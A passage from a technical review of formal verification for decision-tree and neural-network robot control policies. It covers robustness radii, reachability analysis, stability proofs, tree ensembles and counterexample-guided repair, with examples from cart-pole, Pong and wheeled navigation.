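Here s[n] is the feature that test n compares with the threshold tₙ, and δₙ is 1 if the path follows the "true" branch and -1 if it follows the "false" branch. The printed version also lacks the δₙ in front of the threshold. For leaf B, whose path follows the false branch of θ ≤ -0.014, it would require θ to be at least 0.014 instead of at least -0.014. Bastani and colleagues report sensible, finite radii, so these are probably only printing errors.

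*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) gives an algorithm of about twenty lines that avoids solving a linear program for every leaf. The algorithm walks through the tree once, narrowing the box at each test and keeping track of the largest change so far. Its running time is proportional to the number of nodes. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) extends the method to other ways of measuring distance.

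The result holds for a single tree. Many machine-learning systems combine the outputs of many trees, and for these ensembles the problem is NP-complete, according to *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023). Each state lies in one box of every tree, and the number of possible combinations of boxes multiplies with each added tree.

### The 2018 comparison with a network

Bastani and colleagues measured the radius of their 769-node Pong tree in five random states. Each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds, and the radii ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. The same calculation took 36 to 40 seconds per state for the much larger tree produced by DAGGER.

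Reluplex, a verifier built by Katz and colleagues, checked the network. It extends the simplex method, a standard method for linear problems, by letting a candidate solution violate some of the ReLU rules temporarily, then repairing the violations one by one. It splits a neuron into "on" and "off" cases only when it has to, which in practice avoids most of the 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Because Reluplex checks one value of ε at a time, finding the radius to within 0.1 took four runs per state. Four of the states took a total of 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds each, and the fifth was still unfinished after an hour.

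Bastani and colleagues compared the tree's timings with those of a second network, which they trained on the tree's features because the Q-network that the tree copied worked on screen images. The comparison understates the tree's advantage in one respect, because the tree's radii were accurate to within 0.00001.

### What network verifiers can do now

These timings are from 2018, and network verifiers have improved greatly since then. Most leading verifiers now combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation takes a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's output. If the final range rules out a violation, the proof is complete. If it is too wide to rule one out, branch and bound splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each.

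A network with two neurons shows why splitting the problem into cases helps. One neuron computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum, which equals the absolute value of x. For x between −1 and 1, the output never exceeds 1. Simple bounds put each neuron between 0 and 1 and the sum between 0 and 2, because they ignore that the two neurons are never both positive. Splitting at x = 0 lowers the upper bound to 1, because one neuron is always zero in each half. Current tools use tighter bounds than these and process thousands of cases in parallel on graphics chips.

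Developers of tools for verifying neural networks compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports on eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), covers 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

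Several of the 2026 problem sets concern control:

| Problem set | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (300 ReLUs) | 186 | Three tools solved all |
| Stability of a neural drone controller | 80 | Two tools solved all |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | Three tools solved all |
| Image classifiers, chosen to be difficult | 60 | The best tool solved 38 |

The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied originally took between seconds and days to check, and some checks never finished. In 2026, the best tools needed only a few seconds for most problems, with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Part of this speedup comes from faster hardware.

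The 2018 comparison is therefore a poor guide to today's gap. A network with a handful of inputs and a few hundred neurons is often quick to check, and many robot controllers that work from a short list of features are about that size. Large networks that process images are still hard to check, although the best tool solved all 18 problems on an image network with 138 million parameters.

Checking time is still more predictable for trees. The time needed to check a tree's decision depends on the tree's size, while the time for a network also depends on its weights. One of the 2026 problem sets uses a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but its properties become harder to prove. The two leading tools solved all 120 of these problems, but the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, solved 90 per cent.

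The tree algorithm is also easier to trust because it is only twenty lines long, so an engineer can check it by reading it. Network verifiers are complicated programs, and some give wrong answers. In the competition's main track, NeuralSAT returned 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN returned one. The organisers eventually want to make tools supply a proof that another program can check.

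### Ten steps of cart-pole as a formula

Robustness concerns a single decision. A proof that the pole stays up needs the equations of motion as well as the policy.

Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree with one test and two leaves was safe in a version of cart-pole where the cart has to travel right without dropping the pole. They described an unsafe run as a logical formula and gave it to Z3, a solver that determines whether any values of the variables make a formula true. Any such values would be a counterexample, and if there are none, no unsafe run exists.

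For the two-test tree of the running example, the formula would look like this, with −1 for a push left, +1 for a push right and y₀ for the largest permitted angle:

```
Start:      p₀, v₀, θ₀ and ω₀ all lie between −0.05 and 0.05

For each step t from 0 to 9:
  Leaf A:   if θₜ ≤ −0.014                    then aₜ = −1
  Leaf B:   if θₜ > −0.014 and ωₜ ≤ −0.201    then aₜ = −1
  Leaf C:   if θₜ > −0.014 and ωₜ > −0.201    then aₜ = +1
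  Motion:   sₜ₊₁ = A·sₜ + B·aₜ

Violation:  |θₜ| > y₀ for at least one t from 0 to 10
```

In the line for the motion, A and B are tables of fixed numbers used to calculate the next state from the current state and the push. Every condition in the formula is linear, so once the sequence of leaves is known, the rest is a linear program. A tree with two leaves allows at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences over ten steps, and a solver can often discard many of them together. Z3 proved the two-leaf tree safe in 1.5 seconds. A network with 64 ReLUs would allow up to 2⁶⁴⁰ on-off patterns over the same ten steps.

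The proof depends on two simplifications. It covers only ten steps, or a fifth of a second at the usual 50 decisions per second. Proofs over longer runs, like the one by Schilling and colleagues, need other methods. It also replaces the true equations of motion, which contain sines, cosines and products, with a linear approximation. This approximation is very good near the upright position, where the sine of an angle of 0.05 radians differs from the angle by only about 0.00002. But the proof does not bound the total error over ten steps, so it strictly applies only to the linear model, not to the cart. Bastani and colleagues suggest enclosing the true motion between upper and lower linear bounds, which would account for this error.

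### Proving that the pole settles

Under a safe policy, the pole can still wobble forever within its limits. Stability is stronger because it requires the system to approach the target and settle there whenever it starts nearby. For the cart-pole, the target is an upright, motionless pole with the cart at the centre.

Bastani and colleagues distilled a neural network into a tree that balanced a pole. The tree earned the maximum reward, but neither it nor the network was stable. Stability was impossible because the only actions were a full push left and a full push right, so even a perfectly balanced pole got a push. They therefore allowed any force within a range and trained a new tree to copy a different expert, an iterative linear quadratic regulator, which is a classical control method that calculates its actions from a model of the system. The new tree had a single test and two leaves,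 each with a linear formula for the force instead of a fixed action.

The standard way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function V, which plays the role of energy in a system with friction. It has to meet three conditions:

- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive everywhere else in the region.
- V decreases constantly as the system moves, except at the target.

A system that keeps losing this "energy" must end up at the target. The tree makes V easier to find because one leaf's box contains the target and the states around it. Inside that box the tree is a linear controller, and control theory has well-developed tools for those.

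Bastani and colleagues looked for a function of the form V(s) = sᵀPs, a weighted sum of squares and products of the features. They approximated the equations of motion with degree-five polynomials and used sum-of-squares optimisation. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can never be negative, so finding such a sum proves an inequality for infinitely many states. The method took 3.9 seconds to find the largest ρ for which it could show that V decreases wherever V is at most ρ. They report that the resulting region contains every state whose features are all within 0.03 of the target.

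Like the safety proof, this one applies to an approximation of the cart. Its final step also has a gap. Bastani and colleagues take the part of the region V ≤ ρ that lies inside the leaf's box, but a state could start there, leave the box on its way to the target and come under the control of the other leaf. A complete proof needs a ρ small enough that the entire region V ≤ ρ fits inside the box.

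For comparison, the researchers tried a method that searches the state space piece by piece, the only one they knew of that would also work for a network. After more than ten minutes, it had verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume. Tools can now prove stability for some networks too. The 80 stability problems in the 2026 competition concern a neural controller for a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. Two tools proved 68 of them and found counterexamples to the other 12. These proofs also rely on an approximation, since a small neural network replaces the drone's equations of motion.

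### Turning a network into an equivalent tree

A proof about a distilled tree may not hold for the network it imitates. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by converting a ReLU network into a tree that chooses the same action in every state.

The conversion starts at the root with the whole state space and applies three rules to each new node:

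1. If some neuron can be both on and off in the node's region, add a test that separates the two cases. The program works through the layers in order, so the neuron's input is already a linear formula of the features.
2. If every neuron is permanently on or off, but two different actions can still have the highest output, add a test that separates them.
3. If only one action can win, make the node a leaf with that action.

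Before adding a test, the program solves linear programs to make sure that some states fall on each side, so it doesn't build branches that no state could reach.

Chang and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network with two inputs, x₀ and x₁, one hidden neuron and three possible actions. The neuron outputs z = max(0, x₁), and the scores of the three actions are 0.001, 0 and z. The tree first tests whether x₁ ≤ 0. If so, z is zero and action 1 has the highest score. If not, z equals x₁, and a second test, x₁ ≤ 0.001, separates action 1 from action 3. None of the finished tree's three leaves selects action 2, so the network never takes that action. A solver no longer needs a variable for the neuron, because the tree links the inputs directly to the action.

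They call the result a soft decision tree, but it sends each state down only one branch, unlike the soft trees that Silva and colleagues trained. Its tests generally compare a weighted sum of all the features with a threshold. The leaf regions are therefore polyhedra with slanted sides instead of boxes, and checking whether one overlaps with a set of states requires solving a linear program instead of making a few comparisons.

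A tree converted from a neural network can be very large. Its maximum size grows as a power of the width of the network's layers, and the exponent rises with the number of inputs and layers. For a ReLU network with four inputs, two actions and two layers of 64 neurons, the upper limit is about two trillion nodes, multiplied by an unknown constant. Real trees can be much smaller. The cart-pole networks in the experiments had only one or two layers of eight neurons, and every conversion took less than a minute.

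Chang and colleagues then compared how long a solver took to verify each network and its tree. In one task, MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. When they put all the time steps into one formula, as in the Z3 proof, the solver could handle up to 38 steps for a tiny network and 64 for the equivalent tree within its limit of 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours). For cart-pole, it failed beyond ten steps with every controller.

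A step-by-step method went further. It encloses all the states the system can reach after one or two steps in a box, then starts again from there. Using this method, verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for MountainCar over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole over 25 steps. The advantage grew with the number of layers in the network. Because the tree and the network are equivalent, Chang and colleagues suggest keeping the network to control the robot and using the tree only for the proof.

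The researchers used their own solver for both controllers and left a wider comparison with leading network verifiers to future work, so the speed-up may not hold against current tools. Verifiers that split on neurons already build part of the same tree as they run, and they stop splitting wherever their bounds are tight enough to prove the property.

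## How far can a safety proof for the moving robot reach?

A policy can choose a sensible action and the robot can still crash, because earlier actions have made the crash unavoidable. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop. Braking is the right action, but the mistake happened several decisions earlier. A safety proof therefore has to cover many steps.

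The standard method is reachability analysis. It begins with a set of starting states and calculates, step by step, a set that is certain to contain every state the robot can reach from them. If this set never overlaps the unsafe states, no run from those starting states can become unsafe. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) also describes working backwards from the unsafe states to find every state that could lead to them.

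### Moving a box of states through one step

For a tree with axis-aligned splits, each step of the forward analysis goes as follows:

1. Take a box of possible states.
2. Cut it at the tree's thresholds, so that each piece lies in a single leaf region.
3. Move each piece through the equations of motion, using that leaf's action, and draw a new box around the result.
4. Check whether any new box overlaps the unsafe states.
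5. Repeat with the new boxes.

Suppose the pole's angle in the running example lies between -0.03 and 0.01, and its angular velocity between -0.3 and -0.1. The root test cuts this box at θ = -0.014, and the part to the left belongs to leaf A. The other test splits the rest at ω = -0.201 between leaves B and C. The cart's position and velocity need no cuts because the tree doesn't test them.

In the usual version of cart-pole, from the Gymnasium library of test tasks, a push changes the angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second before the next decision, 0.02 seconds later. The three pieces then move roughly like this:

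| Leaf | θ before | ω before | Push | θ after | ω after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -0.030 to -0.014 | -0.30 to -0.10 | left | -0.033 to -0.013 | -0.02 to 0.19 |
| B | -0.014 to 0.010 | -0.30 to -0.201 | left | -0.017 to 0.009 | -0.01 to 0.09 |
| C | -0.014 to 0.010 | -0.201 to -0.10 | right | -0.021 to 0.005 | -0.50 to -0.39 |

If the unsafe states are those with an angle beyond 0.06 in either direction, all three pieces pass.

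The new boxes contain some states that the cart-pole can't reach. In the first row, only a pole that was already swinging left at 0.30 can arrive at an angle of -0.033, and its angular velocity will then be about -0.02. The box also includes an angle of -0.033 with an angular velocity of 0.19, which no starting state leads to. The true set is a slanted shape that doesn't fill the box. The next step moves these extra states along with the reachable ones and draws another box around them all, so the error can grow. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

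### How the pieces multiply

At the next decision, the boxes from leaves A and B each straddle θ = -0.014 and split in two. The box from leaf C also straddles that threshold, but it lies entirely below ω = -0.201, where the policy pushes left on both sides of θ = -0.014, so it can stay whole, making five boxes in total.

In the worst case, every box splits at each decision into as many pieces as the tree has leaves, so a tree with L leaves produces up to Lᵏ pieces after k decisions. For the three-leaf tree, the limit is 59,049 pieces after ten decisions and about 850 billion after 25 decisions, or half a second of balancing. The quadrotor tree has 89 leaves, so its limit after 30 decisions is about 3 × 10⁵⁸.

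Real analyses stay far below these limits because most boxes lie within one or two leaf regions. Schilling and colleagues found that the number of nodes is a poor guide to the difficulty, because many leaves share an action and the robot may never visit some leaves. In their experience, the difficulty depends mostly on how often the reachable set straddles a boundary between actions.

Schilling and colleagues proved that the general problem is undecidable when there is no time limit, so no algorithm can answer every case correctly, even if the physics is so simple that each state variable just changes at the rate set by the action. Their proof builds trees that run computer programs. Two state variables hold counters, and a third holds the number of the current instruction. The tree's tests look up the instruction, and its action updates the variables. A verifier that was always right could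 therefore determine whether any program eventually stops, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do that.

With the same simple physics and a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can always find the answer. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, and all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. These results concern the hardest possible trees and don't rule out a quick proof for a particular robot.

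### What happens between two decisions

A robot can also break a rule between two decisions. The simulated quadrotor has to fly along a corridor and gets a new action every 0.2 seconds, so it could be inside the corridor at each decision but briefly leave it in between. The ten-step cart-pole proof by Bastani and colleagues checks only the moments of decision, and a proof of that kind would not rule this out.

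Schilling and colleagues developed the first algorithm that verifies tree policies in continuous time. It describes a moving set of states with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval large enough to cover everything the polynomial leaves out. For the pole's angle during a push, the polynomial begins

θ(t) = θ₀ + ω₀t + ½αt² + …

where θ₀ and ω₀ range over the starting set and α is the angular acceleration. Putting in the whole interval from 0 to 0.02 seconds for t gives a range that covers every angle between the two decisions. Putting in t = 0.02 gives the set for the next decision.

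Taylor models can follow curved and slanted sets closely, but they are hard to cut at a threshold. The algorithm therefore replaces the set with a box whenever it has to make a cut, and these replacements cause most of the error.

A proof can sometimes cover unlimited time. If all the states the robot could be in at some decision lie within the sets the algorithm has already explored, the robot can't reach any new states after that. The analysis has then found a fixpoint, so any safety property that held up to that decision will always hold.

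### What Schilling and colleagues proved

The proofs cover four simulated systems, including the acrobot, a two-link chain that has to swing its free end up to a certain height.

| System | Nodes in the tree | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | It stays in the corridor and reaches the goal within 30 decisions (6 seconds) |
| Cart-pole | 5 | The pole's angle stays within 0.06 radians for unlimited time |
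| Acrobot | 7 and 9 (two trees) | The free end reaches the goal height |
| Mountain car | 9 | The car reaches the top within 132 steps |

All the analyses ran on a laptop within minutes. Schilling and colleagues give two different times for the quadrotor, 84 seconds and 6.5 minutes. Other researchers had earlier verified the neural network that this tree imitates, but they had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, and each part took between 10 and 59 minutes. The tree was faster to verify, but the two studies used different policies and different software, so the comparison does not show how much of the speed-up comes from using a tree.

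Much of the proof's reach may come from software designed for trees. Schilling and colleagues also gave the cart-pole problem to a general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. It handled the first four decisions in 22 seconds but got stuck at the fifth, when it first had to split a set of states. The general tool has to consider every possible switch at every moment, whereas the specialised algorithm uses the known decision times and follows only the branches that the states can take.

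The unlimited-time result for the cart-pole shows that the pole stays up, but not that the cart stays on the track. The algorithm found a fixpoint only for the pole's angle and angular velocity. That is enough for the pole, because neither the tree's decisions nor the pole's motion depends on the cart's position or velocity. The tree does nothing to keep the cart on the track.

In a preliminary attempt, Schilling and colleagues also could not use the method to verify a harder version of the task, in which the cart-pole starts with the pole hanging down.

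### When neighbouring states get different actions

A tree can give completely different actions in similar states, which did not matter for single decisions but is a disadvantage here. A neural network that outputs a continuous force usually gives similar forces in similar states, so states that start close together tend to stay close together, and one compact set can cover them all.

In the running example, the tree pushes left when an upright pole's angular velocity is -0.202 and right when it is -0.200. At the next decision, the angular velocities are about 0.09 and -0.49, so the difference has grown from 0.002 to almost 0.6. The verifier has to follow two separate sets of states from then on.

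Schilling and colleagues therefore consider tools for networks with continuous outputs unsuitable for trees. But the difficulty comes from the sudden switch between actions, and a network that chooses between a full push left and a full push right has the same problem. The boundary between the two actions is also harder to find in such a network than in a tree. Trees are at the greatest disadvantage when a smooth controller could do the same job.

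### High scores without a proof

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested how well a policy's score predicts its safety. The VESPA system verifies a tree and then fine-tunes it on the failures it finds. Its verifier follows sets of states through the tree from one decision to the next, without checking the motion in between. To save work, it drops any set that lies entirely inside another with the same action.

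The verifier can use boxes or zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes that can have slanted sides, such as parallelograms. An axis-aligned split divides a box exactly into two smaller boxes, but motion turns boxes into slanted shapes, which introduces error. Zonotopes pass through linear motion without error, but a piece cut from a zonotope is generally not a zonotope, so the verifier has to enclose it in a new one. König and colleagues used boxes for cart-pole, where the action switches often, and zonotopes for a version of the mountain car with continuous forces, where position and velocity depend strongly on each other.

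With either shape, the calculated sets contain every state that the modelled robot can reach, and sometimes a few that it can't. A verdict of "safe" is therefore a proof, and the verifier rounds all numbers outwards so that rounding errors can't invalidate it. However, the verifier may raise a false alarm if the only calculated states in the unsafe region are ones that the modelled robot can't reach.

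The researchers trained 21 cart-pole trees with VIPER and 32 policies with SYMPOL, then chose three of each that had scored at least 490 out of 500. A tree counted as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 metres of the centre for 200 steps (four seconds), from every starting state in a small box around the balanced state. The score should be a good guide to safety, since it counts the steps on which the cart-pole stays within these same limits.

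The verifier could not prove any of the six trees safe for 200 steps. For one tree, it could not prove safety beyond 27 steps. It proved all six safe for ten steps, the length of the proof by Bastani and colleagues, so a proof that short would not have distinguished between them.

König and colleagues looked for real failures by simulating runs from 100 million random starts. They found failures for two of the six trees, so those two are definitely unsafe. One of them failed from only 12 of the starts. A test of 1,000 runs, which is generous by the standards of the field, would have about a one in 8,000 chance of including such a failure. The average score doesn't reveal these cases either, because so few bad starts barely change it.

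The other four trees may be safe or unsafe. In one step, the verifier typically enlarges a box by at most 0.02 per cent of its width, but the effects can build up. If the extra area crosses a threshold, the verifier creates a new piece with a different action and has to follow it from then on. In a separate test on 18 cart-pole policies, the researchers divided the part of the starting box that led to the first apparent violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step where the violation had appeared, so the verifier's imprecision had caused a false alarm at that step. False alarms were rare for the mountain car. Of 2,737 starting regions without a proof, 98.6 per cent contained a start from which the car actually missed its goal.

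Smaller starting boxes reduce false alarms but take more work, and the verifier already runs out of memory on cart-pole. VESPA did not complete a 200-step proof for any cart-pole policy, even with a data-centre graphics processor and fine-tuned trees. The five-node tree of Schilling and colleagues has a proof for unlimited time, but the proof does not account for the track. That tree also has only three leaves, whereas the SYMPOL trees have a depth of seven and can have up to 128 leaves.

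Kresse and colleagues report a similar gap between testing and proof for policies that aren't trees. Their controllers are digital circuits that round off each sensor reading, so, like trees, they choose the same action for every state in a box. The same kind of analysis therefore works for them, and it can cover the motion between decisions and prove safety for unlimited time. A controller for a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier reported a possible violation after only three steps. The researchers could not tell whether this was a false alarm or a rare failure that the tests had missed.

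### Policies made of many trees

A tree ensemble often performs better than a single tree. In the usual design for control, each tree gives every action a score, the program adds up the scores, and the robot takes the action with the highest total. With B trees of depth d, a verifier may have to check up to 2^(d × B) combinations of leaves.

Many combinations are impossible. For example, no state can pass one tree's test that x is at most 0 and fail another tree's test that x is at most 5. In *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani wrote a program that skips such combinations. It took about an hour and a half to check the robustness of 25 trees of depth 20 that predict from six inputs whether two vehicles will collide. With 784 inputs (the pixels of an image), the trees share fewer features, so fewer combinations are impossible.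 The program could list all the possible combinations for four trees of depth 10, but had not finished with five trees after 72 hours. This work checked only an ensemble's outputs and did not consider motion.

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues added the robot's motion to the proof in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. Their method replaces the exact state with the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, called predicates. For a cart-pole, these might be whether the pole leans right, whether it is swinging right and whether it has fallen. Each pattern of answers is an abstract state. The program draws an arrow from one abstract state to another if the policy can move at least one real state in the first to a real state in the second. If no chain of arrows leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe.

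A chain that reaches an unsafe state may again be a false alarm. One arrow might come from states where the pole leans slightly, and the next from states where it leans a lot, although no single run follows both arrows. The program then adds a predicate that separates the two cases, such as whether the angle is above 0.1, and tries again.

Jain and colleagues used Veritas, a solver designed for tree ensembles, to decide where the arrows go. It was at least ten times as fast as two general-purpose solvers on all but the smallest problems. The ensembles imitated neural networks and usually performed about as well, but were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. The program proved some ensembles safe in seconds but could not finish verifying the networks they imitated in 12 hours.

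Most of these tasks were puzzles and logistics problems with whole-number states. One involved a real type of robot, the TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled machine that measures distances with a laser scanner. The task was to check whether it would ever drive into a wall that started a given number of steps ahead. Jain and colleagues trained ensembles to imitate a network known to be unsafe, but the ensembles were safe because they turned at the last step, where the network drove into the wall. The researchers call this a coincidence of training. A safety proof for these tree-based surrogates would have given false assurance about the network.

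Schubert and Höller, in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, use binary decision diagrams instead. Each state becomes a string of bits, and a diagram stores a whole set of states as a graph of tests on those bits. Merging identical parts of the graph often lets an enormous set fit in little space. The search begins with all the starting states at once. In each round, it splits the current set by the action the ensemble would choose, applies the actions, and checks the result for unsafe states. It stops when it finds one or when no new states appear.

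The fastest version computes the ensemble's choices only for the states it has just reached, not for the entire state space in advance. Within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, it settled 27 of 30 policies from the benchmarks of Jain and colleagues, while predicate abstraction settled 26. The difference in speed was larger, with one block-stacking policy taking 138 seconds instead of 3,153. But Schubert and Höller's method handles only whole numbers within fixed limits, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot whose position and speed vary continuously.

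### What every proof assumes

All of these proofs apply to a mathematical model of the robot. If the real floor is more slippery than the model's, or a motor is weaker, the robot can leave the reachable set. Schilling and colleagues also assume that the tree receives the exact state at regular intervals and that its action takes effect immediately. An engineer can allow for known errors by enlarging the sets at every step, but larger sets cross more thresholds and cause more false alarms. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, methods that follow sets of states need highly accurate models, and most successes so far involve small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

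The proofs also work only for states with few dimensions. Cart-pole has four, and the quadrotor has six. Halving every feature's starting range makes the analysis more precise but creates 16 boxes for cart-pole and 64 for the quadrotor. For the 213 features that MSVIPER's trees use indoors, it would create about 10⁶⁴. Kresse and colleagues call higher-dimensional systems the most important challenge for future work.

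The engineer must also specify the right property to prove. If the specification covers only the pole's angle, a proof can be valid even though the cart runs off its track. A proof for one set of starting states doesn't cover a robot that someone has nudged outside that set. According to the survey, complete and correct specifications are harder to write when a system is harder to model, as robots often are.

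Where these assumptions are unrealistic, engineers can use weaker checks. Falsification can show that a policy is unsafe by finding a run that breaks the rule, but it cannot show that a policy is safe. Run-time monitoring tracks the robot as it works and stops it when something goes wrong or is predicted to go wrong soon. The survey reports that researchers have used such monitors on real robot arms, including two-armed systems, which are far more complex than any system in the proofs above.

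## How are faults found and repaired in a tree?

A failed proof often comes with a counterexample, such as a starting state from which the robot breaks the rule. An engineer can follow the run from that state through the tree, find the leaf that produced the bad action, and change the leaf or add a test above it. Programs can also search a tree for suspicious leaves or retrain it on its failures. Any repair can introduce new faults elsewhere, so the repaired tree needs to be checked again.

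### A missed ball in toy Pong

Bastani and colleagues carried out a complete repair, from a failed proof to a new one, on a toy version of Pong. The game has a ball, a paddle at the bottom and walls on the other three sides. The five state features are the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities and the paddle's position. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high. The paddle, which is 8 units long, can move left, move right or stay, and the game ends when the ball gets past it.

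The researchers wanted to prove that the paddle never misses. Because a game can go on forever, they set out to show that if the ball starts in the top half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. If so, the same argument covers the next 40 steps, and so on without limit. They chose 40 because a trip down the screen and back is 40 units, and they assumed that the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step. The ball travels in straight lines and bounces without losing speed, so the formula can describe its motion exactly, whereas the ten-step proof for cart-pole needed an approximation.

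The expert, a neural network, earned the maximum reward of 250 in all 50 test runs. VIPER copied it into a tree with 31 nodes, which also played perfectly. The solver, Z3, still found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it.

The original network did not have this counterexample, so distillation had introduced the fault, even though the tree scored as well as the network. Bastani and colleagues note that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

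They examined the counterexample by hand and found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They repaired the tree by adding a node at the top that makes it take a safer action in that region. They also found that they could instead leave the tree unchanged and make the paddle one unit longer. With either change, Z3 proved in just under five seconds that the paddle never misses.

The solver found the fault, and reading the tree then helped to locate its cause. The repair also required an exact model of the game, and engineers rarely have such a model for a real robot.

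### Searching the leaves of a navigation tree

Roth and colleagues repaired much larger trees for wheeled robots without using a model of the robots' motion. For each kind of bad behaviour, they wrote one program to find the responsible nodes and another to change them.

One such behaviour is freezing, when a robot stops in front of obstacles and stays there. Stopping can be sensible if the obstacles are people, who will probably walk on. But if nothing moves, the robot keeps seeing the same state and choosing the same action, so it never leaves.

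The program therefore looks for leaves that stop the robot in front of stationary obstacles. The indoor state describes 70 cells around the robot at three successive moments. For each leaf with a stop action, the program compares the leaf's limits on every cell across the three moments. If the limits are the same, the leaf includes situations in which nothing moves. An adjustable tolerance allows for movement in a few cells. The repair replaces the stop with a turn on the spot, to the left if most of the obstacles are on the right, and otherwise to the right. This search needs no simulation because each leaf's box shows when the robot will stop.

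Oscillation, in which the robot keeps swerving left and right, involves a sequence of actions, so it is not visible in a single leaf. The program runs the tree in simulation and records which leaves are active during the swerving. If a leaf is active only then, the program gives it a slower action. If the robot also uses the leaf in normal driving, the program splits the leaf with a new test and slows the robot down only on the side with the swerving states.

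For vibration on rough ground, the researchers either shifted the thresholds of tests on the robot's roll and pitch speeds or substituted slower actions. The results were:

| Fault | Nodes in the tree | Nodes changed or added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing, indoors | 319 | 12 | 100% | 5% |
| Oscillation, indoors | 1,429 | 11 | 96% | 6% |
| Oscillation, outdoors | 17 | 2 | 0.092 | 0.076 |
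| Vibration, outdoors | 17 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Outdoors, oscillation fell by 17 per cent and vibration by 9 per cent. The freezing figures are percentages of trials, but Roth and colleagues describe the indoor oscillation figures both as percentages of trials and as percentages of time steps. The freezing result comes from a tree trained with single-scenario VIPER, not with their own method, MSVIPER. In MSVIPER's best case, the search flagged 30 of 199 nodes as possible causes of freezing.

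When the researchers tested edited trees on physical robots, they saw less freezing and smoother driving. But they do not say whether the indoor percentages come from these tests or from simulation. They also give no collision or success rates for the edited trees. Those rates matter because a robot that turns on the spot no longer counts as frozen but may still never reach its goal.

On a physical robot, an engineer also has to check that the policy, not the hardware, is at fault. In *A Decision Tree-based Monitoring and Recovery Framework for Autonomous Robots*, Peddi and Bezzo (2023) trained a separate tree to identify sensor and actuator failures from the difference between the robot's predicted and actual motion.

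### Measuring the efficiency of an edit

Roth and colleagues propose two measures of how much an edit achieves for its size:

objective efficiency = fractional improvement / number of nodes changed

relative efficiency = fractional improvement / share of nodes changed

The freezing rate fell from 100 to 5 per cent, an improvement of 0.95. Dividing this by 12 nodes gives an objective efficiency of 0.079. Those nodes are 3.8 per cent of the tree, so the relative efficiency is about 25.

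Both measures give higher scores to smaller edits, which are easier to review, but they can rank the worse repair higher. MSVIPER's indoor oscillation repair changed 11 nodes and had an objective efficiency of 0.085, while the single-scenario tree needed 31 changes and scored 0.032. Multiplying each score by the number of changes gives an improvement of about 94 per cent for MSVIPER's tree and 99 per cent for the single-scenario tree, so the less efficient edit apparently removed more of the oscillation. Relative efficiency also doubles when the same edit is made in a tree twice the size, although the larger tree is harder to inspect.

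Some of the printed figures are also unreliable. For vibration, the formulas give 0.094 and 1.6, but the paper prints -0.084 and 8.29. Its list of slower replacement actions also appears to contain errors. One entry replaces a slow turn on the spot with the same turn in the opposite direction, and another replaces a slow turn with driving straight ahead. These entries may only be misprints, but if the robot used them, the edit would introduce a fault.

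### Retraining on the failures

Engineers can let the policy learn a new action instead of choosing one by hand. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) describes the usual loop of finding counterexamples, changing the policy to remove them, and searching again. If a verifier does the searching and the loop ends, the policy is safe. In general, though, the loop is not guaranteed to end.

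The earlier *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) gets its corrections from a safety controller that overrides the learned policy's dangerous actions. The policy then trains on these overrides so that the controller has to intervene less often.

The VESPA system by König and colleagues applies the counterexample loop to trees. When its verifier finds a set of states that crosses a safety limit, the program takes the part of the set beyond the limit and works backwards through the recorded actions to an earlier region, because training from states where the robot has already failed would be useless. It goes back ten steps for cart-pole and all 200 for the mountain car, where the first few swings can decide whether the car reaches the top.

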